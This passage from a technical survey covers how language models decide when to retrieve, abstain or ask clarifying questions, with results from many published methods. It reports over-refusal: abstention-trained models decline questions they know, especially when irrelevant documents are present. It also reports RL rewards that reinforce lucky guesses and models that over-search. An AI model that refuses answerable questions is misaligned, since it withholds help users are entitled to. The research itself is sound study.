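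1. The model drafts its next sentence.
2. If every token has a high enough probability, the sentence stays.
3. If some tokens are uncertain, the system uses the draft as a search query.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the documents in view, then moves on to the next one.

Drafting ahead helps with long answers because the draft sentence mentions Eugene Parker's birthplace, which the question "Tell me about Eugene Parker" does not. A second version of FLARE instead instructs the model to write a search command whenever it needs information.

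Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRLA*, point out two ways a retrieval trigger based on output uncertainty can fail. A model can write "I don't know" with high probability, so the trigger doesn't start a search when one is most needed. A model that knows a fact may also split its probability between two ways of phrasing it, which sets off a needless search.

Their own system uses the model's activations instead. It finds a direction that separates confident from unconfident statements, then scores each new token by its position along that direction. In the Parker example, the model writes in its draft that Parker was born in Chicago. The score drops at the doubtful words, so the system runs a search and corrects the birthplace to Houghton, Michigan. It leaves the doubtful words out of the query so that they don't skew the results. A separate filter detects refusals and also triggers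 a search.

With Mistral-7B, this method scored 76.4% on trivia questions and 61.8% on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. FLARE scored 72.4% and 48.3%, and searching once before every answer scored 62.7% and 51.9%. FLARE beat the single search on trivia but trailed it on PopQA, where the model nearly always needs to search.

MeCo, a system by Li and colleagues, applies a probe to a decision the model has already made. The model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool, then gives a short explanation. The probe scores the activations at that first word. Correct "Yes" answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "No" answers tend to score lower than incorrect ones, so MeCo uses labelled examples to fit a separate threshold for each word.

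On a test of when to retrieve, Llama-3-8B's plain yes-or-no decisions were right 63% of the time. Putting a threshold on the probability of "Yes" raised this to 75%, and MeCo's probe reached 76%, so the probe was barely more accurate than the threshold. The test was also easy, because a model could do well by recognising the topic. Half of the questions concerned common facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, and half concerned news published after the models' training.

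Chen and colleagues use a plainer trigger that needs no training. The model writes a complete answer of T tokens, and the system computes

u = −(1/T) log P(answer | question),

then searches if u is above a threshold. Their thresholds are strict. At u = 0.01, the model skips the search only if its tokens have an average probability (a geometric mean) of at least 99%. Qwen2.5-72B then searched for 70.5% of questions and matched the reference answer exactly 40.3% of the time, compared with 38.8% when it always searched. Chen and colleagues also changed how the system chooses documents, so the trigger can't take credit for the whole gain.

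### Learning from labelled questions

A developer can also train a model to decide when to retrieve. Adaptive-RAG trains a small, separate language model to sort questions into three levels of difficulty. The main model answers the easiest questions directly, searches once for the middle group, and searches repeatedly for the hardest. This works with any main model because it doesn't require access to that model's weights or probabilities.

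The drawback, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the classifier's judgement may not match what the main model can do. In one of their baselines, Qwen2.5-72B judged that about half of the questions needed a search. When the same model answered the questions, it scored 38.5%, almost as high as when it always searched. But it had skipped searches that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B needed, so the smaller model scored 32.0% under the same judgements, against 35.8% when it always searched.

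Other methods add special tokens to the main model's vocabulary and train it to decide for itself when to retrieve. In Self-RAG, the model learns to produce a token that calls for retrieval, and the system searches when the probability of that token passes a threshold. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Routing RAG* that Self-RAG's training labels depend only on the nature of the question, so they don't reflect what the particular model knows.

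Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, take the labels from the model's own attempts:

1. The model answers a training question without any documents.
2. If it is right, the question goes into the training set with the correct answer as the target.
3. If it is wrong, the question goes in with a retrieval token as the target. A second example gives the question together with a useful passage and has the correct answer as its target.

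Llama-2-7B, trained this way on the SQuAD question set, triggered a search on 84% of PopQA questions. On those questions, a passage raised its accuracy from 9.9% to 33.4%. On the rest, its accuracy was 62.9% without a passage and would have fallen to 57.7% with one. The model had clearly learned something about which questions it could answer without searching, but the gain was modest. Skipping the search on 16% of questions, with a gain of about 5 points on those questions, raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points compared with giving the same model a passage every time. The gain over a separate model trained to search every time was 1.6 points.

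One weakness of this labelling method is that a wrong answer doesn't mean a search would help. Applied to GPT-3's results on PopQA, the method would label 66% of questions "retrieve", although the retrieved passage helped on only 17%.

A better method is to compare the model's answers with and without retrieval. If only the answer with documents is right, the label is "retrieve". If only the answer without them is right, or both are, the label is "answer directly", since a search would use extra compute without improving the answer. If both are wrong, neither label is correct, and the best response may be to abstain. Both answers were wrong for almost half of the questions in PopQA, so how a developer labels these questions strongly affects how often the trained model searches. Some developers instead compare the probability of the correct answer in each case, which gives a preference even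 when both answers are wrong.

### The model as its own source

Wu and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to the model. With retrieval, the model gets a page of relevant text before it answers. Without it, the model has to answer at once. It may know more than it can produce in a few words, so Self-Routing RAG also lets it write out what it knows first. The labels come from a comparison of the two kinds of text:

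1. For each training question, the model writes five different passages of background knowledge.
2. A search engine retrieves five passages from Wikipedia.
3. The system measures how probable each of the ten passages makes the correct answer.
4. It takes the five best passages, and the source that supplied most of them becomes the label.

An example is labeled "self" if three of the best five came from the model. Across three models, 47% of the 53,042 training examples got this label. In a trial on four question sets, letting Llama-2-7B write a passage first changed which source was preferred for 16% to 39% of examples.

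The model then trains on the sum of three losses, which teach it to choose the source, to write useful passages, and to answer from the chosen text:

loss = −log P(source | question) − log P(best own passage | question) − log P(answer | question, best passage).

The middle term applies only when the label is "self". In a second stage, a preference loss replaces it and trains the model to favour its most useful passage over its least useful one.

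Fine-tuning changes what the model can do, so labels made beforehand may be out of date. Wu and colleagues therefore run the fine-tuned model on the training questions again and record which source now works better. For a new question, the system finds the 30 training questions with the most similar activations. It then multiplies the model's probability for "Wikipedia" by the share of those 30 questions for which Wikipedia was better. If both are 0.4, the product is 0.16, which is above the threshold of 0.1 used for Llama-2-7B, so the system searches.

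Llama-2-7B trained with Self-Routing averaged 64.8% over four question sets while searching for 64% of questions. A model trained on ordinary with-and-without labels averaged 59.7% and searched for 86%. The Self-Routing model still scored 63.4% when it searched for every question, so 3.7 points of its 5.1-point gain came from using the retrieved text better and only 1.4 from deciding when to search.

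Self-Routing RAG and Self-RAG were poor at deciding when to retrieve. Self-Routing RAG had an AUROC of 0.57 for identifying the questions where retrieval was strictly better, and Self-RAG had 0.50, which is chance. It is harder to predict whether a search will help than whether an answer is correct, for which published AUROCs are mostly much higher.

Given such results, elaborate methods may not be worth the trouble. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight published adaptive retrieval systems with 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores. The scores gave similar answer accuracy, took less computation and were better at identifying what the model knew.

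When the researchers tested the methods on new kinds of question, identification got much worse but answer accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because searching often makes no difference to whether an answer is right, as was the case for 73% of the answers in the PopQA table. A system can therefore score well on accuracy with a poor estimate of its own knowledge, so developers need to measure the two separately.

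### Rewarding the search by its result

RL fine-tuning removes the need for labels showing when to retrieve. In Search-R1, the model reasons in text, writes a search query when it chooses to, reads the results and continues until it gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and it applies to every token the model wrote in the attempt. From this reward, the model can learn when to search, how to phrase the query and when to stop.

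In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared this simple reward with three methods that give separate credit to individual steps, using the same data and search engine. The simple reward gave the best average in three of five settings. With Qwen3-8B, the trained model made 1.7 searches per question, well below the limit of four.

A reward for the final answer is the same whether the model found the answer by searching or guessed it. Zhao and colleagues found that the copy of Wikipedia commonly used for this training lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from parametric knowledge in many cases. For 831 of them, every attempt was right, so the rewards were equal and produced no update. The other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set,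 had both right and wrong attempts, and the resulting updates may mostly have reinforced good guesses.

Adding the missing documents improved the trained models by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did. When the researchers removed the affected questions instead, the two versions of Wikipedia gave almost the same results.

A reward that depends only on the answer also gives no reason to avoid a needless search. The simplest fix is to subtract a charge. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, train a small network that decides when a reasoning model should search, using

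reward = F1 − λ₁ × (number of searches) − λ₂ × (time spent searching),

where F1 measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference. They lower λ₁ from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. Ignoring the time charge, a search at first has to raise the expected F1 by half a point to be worth making, and later by only a tenth.

Two designs from 2025 penalise tool calls only when the answer is correct. OTC multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the model makes more tool calls. IKEA gives a correct answer a larger reward if it took fewer searches, and gives a wrong answer a small reward if the model tried to search. This combination is meant to favour internal knowledge when it is sufficient without discouraging search when it isn't.

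Subtracting and multiplying lead to different behaviour, as the following example shows. Compare a charge of 0.1 per search with a factor of 0.8.

| Chance of being right | Reward after subtracting 0.1 | Reward after multiplying by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard question: 5% without a search, 12% with one | 0.02, so answer directly | 0.096, so search |
| Easy question: 85% without a search, 96% with one | 0.86, so search | 0.77, so answer directly |

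Multiplying directs searches towards questions the model would probably get wrong. But it doesn't penalize searches that lead to a wrong answer, so even the slightest chance of success justifies another search on an almost hopeless question.

### Searching too much and too little

Models often search when searching can't help. Toolformer, an early system that learned to use tools through self-supervision, called its search engine for 99.3% of questions, according to Labruna and colleagues.

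Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable ones asked about the future, contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail. The researchers matched them with answerable questions of similar length and subject. To measure efficiency, they divided the total cost of all replies by the number of correct ones, counting an abstention as correct when the question had no answer. The cost of a reply was

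tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches.

Giving the models a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but doubled the cost per correct reply, from 382 to 765. On unanswerable questions, the rate of correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it.

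As the researchers raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept getting worse and the cost kept rising. Raising the model's reasoning setting from low to high added half a point on answerable questions, but lost more than a point on unanswerable ones and almost tripled the cost.

Search results are part of the problem, because few web pages state that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that they were unanswerable. Models abstained correctly about 90% of the time or more when all the informative documents indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. When a search turns up no answer, a model can easily respond by searching again.

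When the prompt told six of the models to consider that a question might be unanswerable, abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2% and the cost per correct reply fell by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions dropped by 1.5 points. The models could evidently recognise some unanswerable questions but didn't abstain on them by default.

Models can also search too rarely. When Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it needed to search, it output "yes" for 0.1% of questions. It scored 22.9%, the same as with no search engine. Always searching would have raised its score to 35.8%.

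### Retrieval during reasoning

Reasoning models often discover what they need only partway through a problem. Guo and colleagues split the model's working into steps of about 127 tokens and compute an uncertainty score after each:

U = 0.40 × U(stated) + 0.35 × U(names) + 0.25 × U(agreement).

The first term is based on the model's reported confidence in the current conclusion. The second measures how poorly or ambiguously the document collection covers the people and things named in the step. For important steps, the third compares three alternative continuations. A small trained network then uses the score, the reasoning so far and the earlier searches to decide whether to search.

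In one example, the model had to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. It recalled the year with a stated uncertainty of 0.31 and continued without searching. Its stated uncertainty about the film was 0.68, so the system searched to check the answer. A second search found the director. A method that searches after every sentence made four searches for the same question.

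On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored as follows:

| Method | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 48.7 | 0 |
| One search at the start | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Search after every sentence | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 2.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | 71.2 | 1.8 |
| The same system with random timing | 62.7 | 1.8 |

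The last two rows isolate the effect of good timing, which added 8.5 points. Of the three signals, stated confidence mattered most, and removing it lowered the score by 2.8 points. This is somewhat surprising, because stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly in other tests. But here the system uses it only to help identify a doubtful step, and combines it with the two other signals.

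Shakya and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an optional search tool through its prompt, with no additional training. They tested it on GSM8K and the much harder MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MATH-500, the agent scored about 6 points higher than the same model reasoning without search. Its accuracy was highest on the problems for which it did not search, at 63.7%, compared with 44.2% for plain reasoning on the whole set. Shakya and colleagues read this as a sign that the agent can recognize when it lacks the knowledge to solve a problem.

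But that comparison sets the agent's chosen problems against all 500, and the chosen ones may simply have been easier. The published counts allow a fairer comparison on the same problems:

| MATH-500 problems | Number | Plain reasoning | Agent with optional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did not search | 306 | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Agent searched | 194 | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| All | 500 | 44.2% | 50.4% |

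The problems the agent answered without searching were also easier for plain reasoning. So 9.4 points of the 19.5-point difference reflect easier problems, and the other 10.1 are a real improvement on the same problems. That improvement can't come from retrieved text, because the agent retrieved none. The two methods used different prompts, which could explain it. Testing the agent's prompt with a search tool that returns nothing would help show whether they do. On the problems where the agent did search, it correctly answered 25 that plain reasoning got wrong and missed 25 that plain reasoning got right.

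The agent's choice to search weakly predicts whether plain reasoning would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.62. Plain reasoning scored 53.6% on the problems where the agent did not search and 29.4% on those where it did. The official difficulty level explains some of this gap, since the agent searched for 14% of the problems at the easiest of the five levels and 60% at the hardest. If the agent's choice had depended only on the level, plain reasoning would have scored about 48% on the unsearched problems. The actual 53.6% is higher than chance would readily explain, so the agent was responding to something beyond the official level.

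That could be knowledge of its own abilities or a finer sense of which problems are hard for any model. The way to tell them apart is to test, as Kadavath and colleagues did, whether a model predicts its own successes better than those of another model of similar ability. Shakya and colleagues did not run this test.

On GSM8K, there is almost no evidence of self-knowledge. The agent searched on only 92 of 1,319 problems. Plain reasoning got 79% of those right and 82% of the rest, so the problems it searched on were only slightly harder. Searching corrected 6 wrong answers among the 92 and made 14 correct ones wrong.

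## How do models learn from examples to abstain?

If a model has no search tool, or its search finds nothing useful, its best reply to a question it can't answer is "I don't know". Much of the early work used supervised fine-tuning to teach this reply. The developer tests the model on questions with known answers, changes the target replies for those it gets wrong to "I don't know" or to an uncertain answer, and fine-tunes the model on the resulting dataset.

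### Where known ends and unknown begins

A model often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the developer has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a model answers ten questions ten times each and gets them right 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 times. The table shows the labels each cut-off produces and what a model that followed them perfectly would score, with 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

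| "Known" means right at least | Target is an answer | Target is "I don't know" | Expected right | Expected wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 5 times in 10 | 6 | 4 | 5.3 | 0.7 | +3.2 |
| 8 times in 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 | +3.8 |
| 10 times in 10 | 3 | 7 | 3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |

The cut-off plays the same role as the threshold in Chow's rule. At this penalty the threshold is 75%, so a cut-off of 8 in 10 scores best. In general, a cut-off of t suits a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), which is about 0.11 for 1 in 10, 1 for 5 in 10, and infinite for 10 in 10. Fine-tuning builds the penalty into the model, so changing it later usually means making new labels and training again.

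Published methods have used both extremes. Yang, Chern and colleagues counted a question as known if the model got it right at least once in ten attempts, while Cheng, Sun and colleagues required all ten. The two rules would label six of the ten questions above differently. The strict rule is sensitive to luck, since a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting it right in all ten attempts.

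### Four designs

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) split the training set into certain and uncertain questions according to whether the model's single answer to each question matched the correct one. They tried two ways of writing the uncertain examples. One replaces the answer with a phrase such as "It is not known". The other, their main method, keeps the correct answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure, followed by "I am unsure". Certain examples end with "I am sure". After training, the probability the model assigns to "sure" contributes to a confidence score.

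With the replacement method, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions in ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and got 87% of those right. The same model fine-tuned on the correct answers to every question answered 67% of all the questions correctly. Abstaining cut wrong answers from about 33% of all questions to 6%, but it also cut right answers from 67% to 38%.

For the "sure or unsure" version, Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. For LLaMA-13B, it rose from 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.9 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, but barely changed on ParaRel, at 94.0 and 94.4. The trained 13B model also refused 96% to 98% of questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so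 a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed separate scores for the two things a developer wants to know. Each compares the model before and after training:

- Prudence is the share of questions on which the new model abstains, among those that neither version answers correctly.
- Over-conservativeness is the share of questions on which the new model abstains, among those the old model answered correctly.

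The honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness). A model that never abstains and one that always abstains both score 50%.

They trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on 8,000 trivia questions with three kinds of label. The first used the 1-in-10 cut-off. The second added a statement of confidence to known answers, based on how often the model had been right. The third turned each of the ten attempts into its own training example, so a question with nine right answers and one wrong one appeared nine times with an answer and once with "I'm not able to provide an answer".

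| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Cut-off of 1 in 10 | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Ten examples per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

The original model was 73.7% accurate. Labels that showed how often the model had been right produced better decisions than a single yes-or-no label. Training hardly changed GPT-4's ratings of the model on other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing.

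Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built a larger dataset, Idk ("I don't know"), from about 79,000 trivia questions. They made a separate version for each model, based on that model's ten attempts at each question. Under their strict cut-off, 55% of the test questions counted as unknown to Llama-2-7B-chat. Their main measure adds the share of questions the model answers correctly to the share it rightly refuses, so refusing every question would score 55%. Fine-tuning raised the model's score to 74.8%, from 66.9% with a prompt alone.

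The fourth design needs no questions at all. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added an IDK token to the model's vocabulary and continued its training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token. The part that moves is

λ = Π × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the model's top token),

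where Π is a ceiling set at 0.5. Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, and the loss is

−0.7 log P(France) − 0.3 log P(IDK).

The model still learns that the answer is France, but it also learns to give some probability to IDK. When its top prediction is right, λ is zero and an extra term, −log(1 − P(IDK)), penalises any probability it gives to IDK. The ceiling and this extra term matter because a naive version of the loss taught the model to predict IDK for almost everything. Even with both, training broke down in the two smallest models, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

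Cohen and colleagues compared the trained Mistral-7B with several methods that left the model unchanged:

| Method | Trivia: right among answered | Trivia: right among all | PopQA: right among answered | PopQA: right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on the first token's probability | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
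| IDK token | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On trivia questions, the token removed errors without reducing the number of right answers. On PopQA's questions about obscure facts, however, the model lost 42% of its previous right answers. The method also required training on a billion more tokens, and it treats every wrong prediction as ignorance, even where many continuations would be equally good. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying it only to tokens such as names.

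### Why the labels must fit the model

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why training on facts a model lacks teaches it to make answers up. If nothing in the weights connects a question to its answer, the model can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of reply unfamiliar questions usually get. The best such blind guess is the single distribution over replies, P, that minimises

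Σ loss(P, target reply), summed over the unfamiliar examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from the mix of replies attached to the examples. If the replies are all specific names and dates, it learns to produce a plausible name or date, and if they are all "I don't know", it learns to say that.

Kang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B on three versions of a trivia set. When every example was labeled with the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labeled "I don't know", the model abstained more as the questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were placed at random, its tendency to abstain no longer depended on familiarity. So when a model abstains depends on which training examples are labeled "I don't know". The result also fits the unknown-name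 features that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how much fine-tuning on unknown facts harms a model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of equal size.

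The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, most of them had not sunk in and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A straight-line fit describes the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. With half of each kind, learning only the known examples gives 40.6%, and learning the unknown ones as well brings it down to 36.4%. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model to completion on unknown facts alone. It then got only 56% right on the type of question that the original model had reliably answered, compared with 98% after training on well-known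 facts.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Sun and colleagues that suggests one possible mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

These findings matter for choosing between Zhang and colleagues' two formats. Adding "I am unsure" after a correct answer still trains the model on facts it may not know, while replacing the answer avoids this. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, which probably limited the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on facts the model sometimes gets right gave better overall accuracy than training only on facts it always gets right (43.6% against 40.5%). This is a reason not to use a cut-off of ten correct answers out of ten, which would stop the model from training on the answers to less certain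 facts.

Labels made for another model work less well. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on labels made for Mistral-7B instead of its own, its combined score fell from 74.8% to 69.0%. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B, it fell to 61.9%. The mismatch may explain only part of the drop, because those sets also contained more "I don't know" labels, which by itself makes a model refuse more. Kang and colleagues' random-label test is better evidence because it kept the number of labels the same.

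Like retrieval labels, abstention labels can become outdated during training, even if they were made for the right model. The original LLaMA-13B got 42% of the ParaRel test questions right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%. Labels made before training therefore mark as unknown many questions that the model could have learned to answer. The version trained to refuse answered 44% of questions, close to the 42% that the original model got right, as if it had learned no new answers. Any later update that adds knowledge creates the same problem if the developer reuses the old refusals.

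### Over-refusal

The main drawback of this training is over-refusal. After fine-tuning on the Idk dataset, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 43% of the test questions that it had previously answered correctly in all ten attempts. These refused questions made up 19% of the test, compared with 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

One likely reason is that a single sentence was the target for more than half of the examples, so the model practised it far more than any particular answer. Supervised fine-tuning also never shows the model that refusing a known question is a mistake. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same question. For a known question, the preferred reply y₊ is a correct answer and the rejected reply y₋ is "I don't know". For an unknown question, "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer. The loss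 is

−log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from π₀. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

| Llama-2-7B-chat | Right answers | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
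| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

DPO recovered the lost answers but reduced the number of correct refusals. Another version trained one model on all the cut-offs at once, with the desired level of caution stated in the prompt. A user could make this model abstain more or less often without retraining it.

Later tests on newer models found larger losses. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ParaRel. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel, and from 68.4% to 26.3% on trivia questions, which it had not trained on. The trivia share fell to 24.0% with labels based on semantic entropy, but only to 55.3% when the untrained model was shown examples of refusals in its prompt.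 The change of subject accounts for some of this loss. An and Xu also blame giving each whole question a single label, so they instead use RL to reward the confidence of each sampled answer.

Retrieved documents make over-refusal worse. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues measured how often Qwen-2.5-7B, with and without documents, refused questions it could usually answer from parametric knowledge. Besides R-Tuning, they tried fine-tuning the model with irrelevant documents in the prompt, keeping the correct answer as the target if the model knew it.

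| Share of known questions refused | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

With ten irrelevant documents, R-Tuning still raised the combined share of right answers and proper refusals from 29.0% to 45.7%, because refusal was the right response to many of the questions. Fine-tuning with irrelevant documents raised it to 62.0%. But when one document was useful, the model without refusal training did best, at 86.3%, while the two trained models scored 83.0% and 78.7%. Zhou and colleagues found that the trained models tended to refuse questions outside their own knowledge even when a document supplied the answer. This is another form of stale label, because the training examples recorded what the model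 knew by itself, and the document had changed what it could answer.

### Setting a threshold afterwards

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged, compute a confidence score for each answer, and withhold answers that score too low. If the penalty for errors changes, the developer only has to adjust the threshold. In Cohen and colleagues' trivia test, using agreement among sampled answers as the score came within 4 points of the IDK token's accuracy on answered questions. This method needed no training but required several samples per question. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for training. On ParaRel, LLaMA-13B reached an average precision of 95.4 after learning to state its uncertainty, compared with 89.4 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model that used agreement among ten answers.

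A threshold tuned by trial and error carries no promise about future errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to supply one. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the procedure as a search for the right threshold on a confidence score. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a maximum error rate α and collects n questions with known answers.
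2. The model answers them all, and each answer gets a confidence score.
3. For each threshold t, the developer counts W(t), the number of wrong answers with a score of at least t.
4. The system uses the lowest threshold for which (W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 questions and α = 5%, the threshold must let through at most 49 wrong answers. Adding 1 for a possible wrong answer to the next question gives at most 50 wrong answers out of 1,000. If the next question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 5%.

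This guarantee holds whatever the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score forces the system to abstain more. The error rate it limits is measured over all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 20% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a quarter of the answers users see are wrong. The guarantee is also an average, so errors can be much more common on one subject than another.

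*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* measures confidence by asking the model how similar its own sampled answers are. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit on the question sets tested. The method abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on a set with long answers, and performed about the same on short trivia answers. Whether a free-form answer counts as wrong depends on an automatic judgement of whether two texts match, so the method also calibrates the threshold for a match.

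The guarantee depends on the calibration questions being representative of those the system will face. It no longer holds if a developer sets the threshold on questions without documents and then adds a search tool that sometimes returns irrelevant pages.

Irrelevant documents can make a simple uncertainty threshold refuse too often. When Zhou and colleagues gave ten of them to Qwen-2.5-7B, without refusal training, the threshold withheld 77% of the answers to questions the model knew. This over-refusal rate fell to 28% when they added a step that compared the model's uncertainty with and without the documents, so that the system could fall back on parametric knowledge. Adding fine-tuning on irrelevant documents reduced the rate to 18% and gave the best overall result, with 73% of questions either answered correctly or properly refused.

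## How do models learn to ask, and to choose between asking and searching?

A model can use a knowledge estimate to decide when to abstain, but not when to ask the user a question. This is because it may be able to answer every reading of a request correctly and still be unable to determine which one the user meant.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, treat asking as a separate prediction problem. A question helps only if the model would answer wrongly without the user's reply and correctly with it. In a revised version, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example "Who won the US Open?". The model answers "Novak Djokovic", but the user meant the women's singles. The model would have answered "Coco Gauff" if the user had specified that.

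| | Right with the user's reply | Wrong with the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | Answer directly | Answer directly |
| Wrong without it | Ask | Search or abstain |

A low knowledge estimate places a request in the bottom row but doesn't show which of the two cells it belongs in. Asking about every ambiguous request doesn't work either, because many have one obvious reading, as with "She's from Boston", which hardly ever means Boston, Georgia.

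Zhang and Choi tested how much clarification could help by showing GPT-3.5 every reading of each request and having it write clarifying questions and replies. These questions were probably better than a model could write without seeing the readings. GPT-3's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 51.8% to 61.8% when it received such an exchange with every question. That test sampled readings according to what people usually meant. The gain was larger when every reading counted equally, from 22.7% to 40.8%, because a direct answer tends to miss the rarer readings.

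The model also has to be able to use the reply. In a test on ambiguous English sentences with two possible French translations, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50.0% to 85.8% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 50.0% to 40.9%. Zhang and Choi attribute the drop to Llama 2's weak translation.

### Simulating what users might mean

Zhang and Choi's own method, Intent-Sim, applies the idea behind semantic entropy to users' intentions instead of the model's answers:

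1. The model writes a clarifying question for the request.
2. It plays the part of the user and writes several replies to that question.
3. The system groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

Take a model that knows both casts of *The Jungle Book*. Asked who voiced the snake, it says "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so its semantic entropy is 0. But when it simulates ten replies to "Which film do you mean?", six name the 2016 film and four the 1967 cartoon. The entropy of the intents is

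−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

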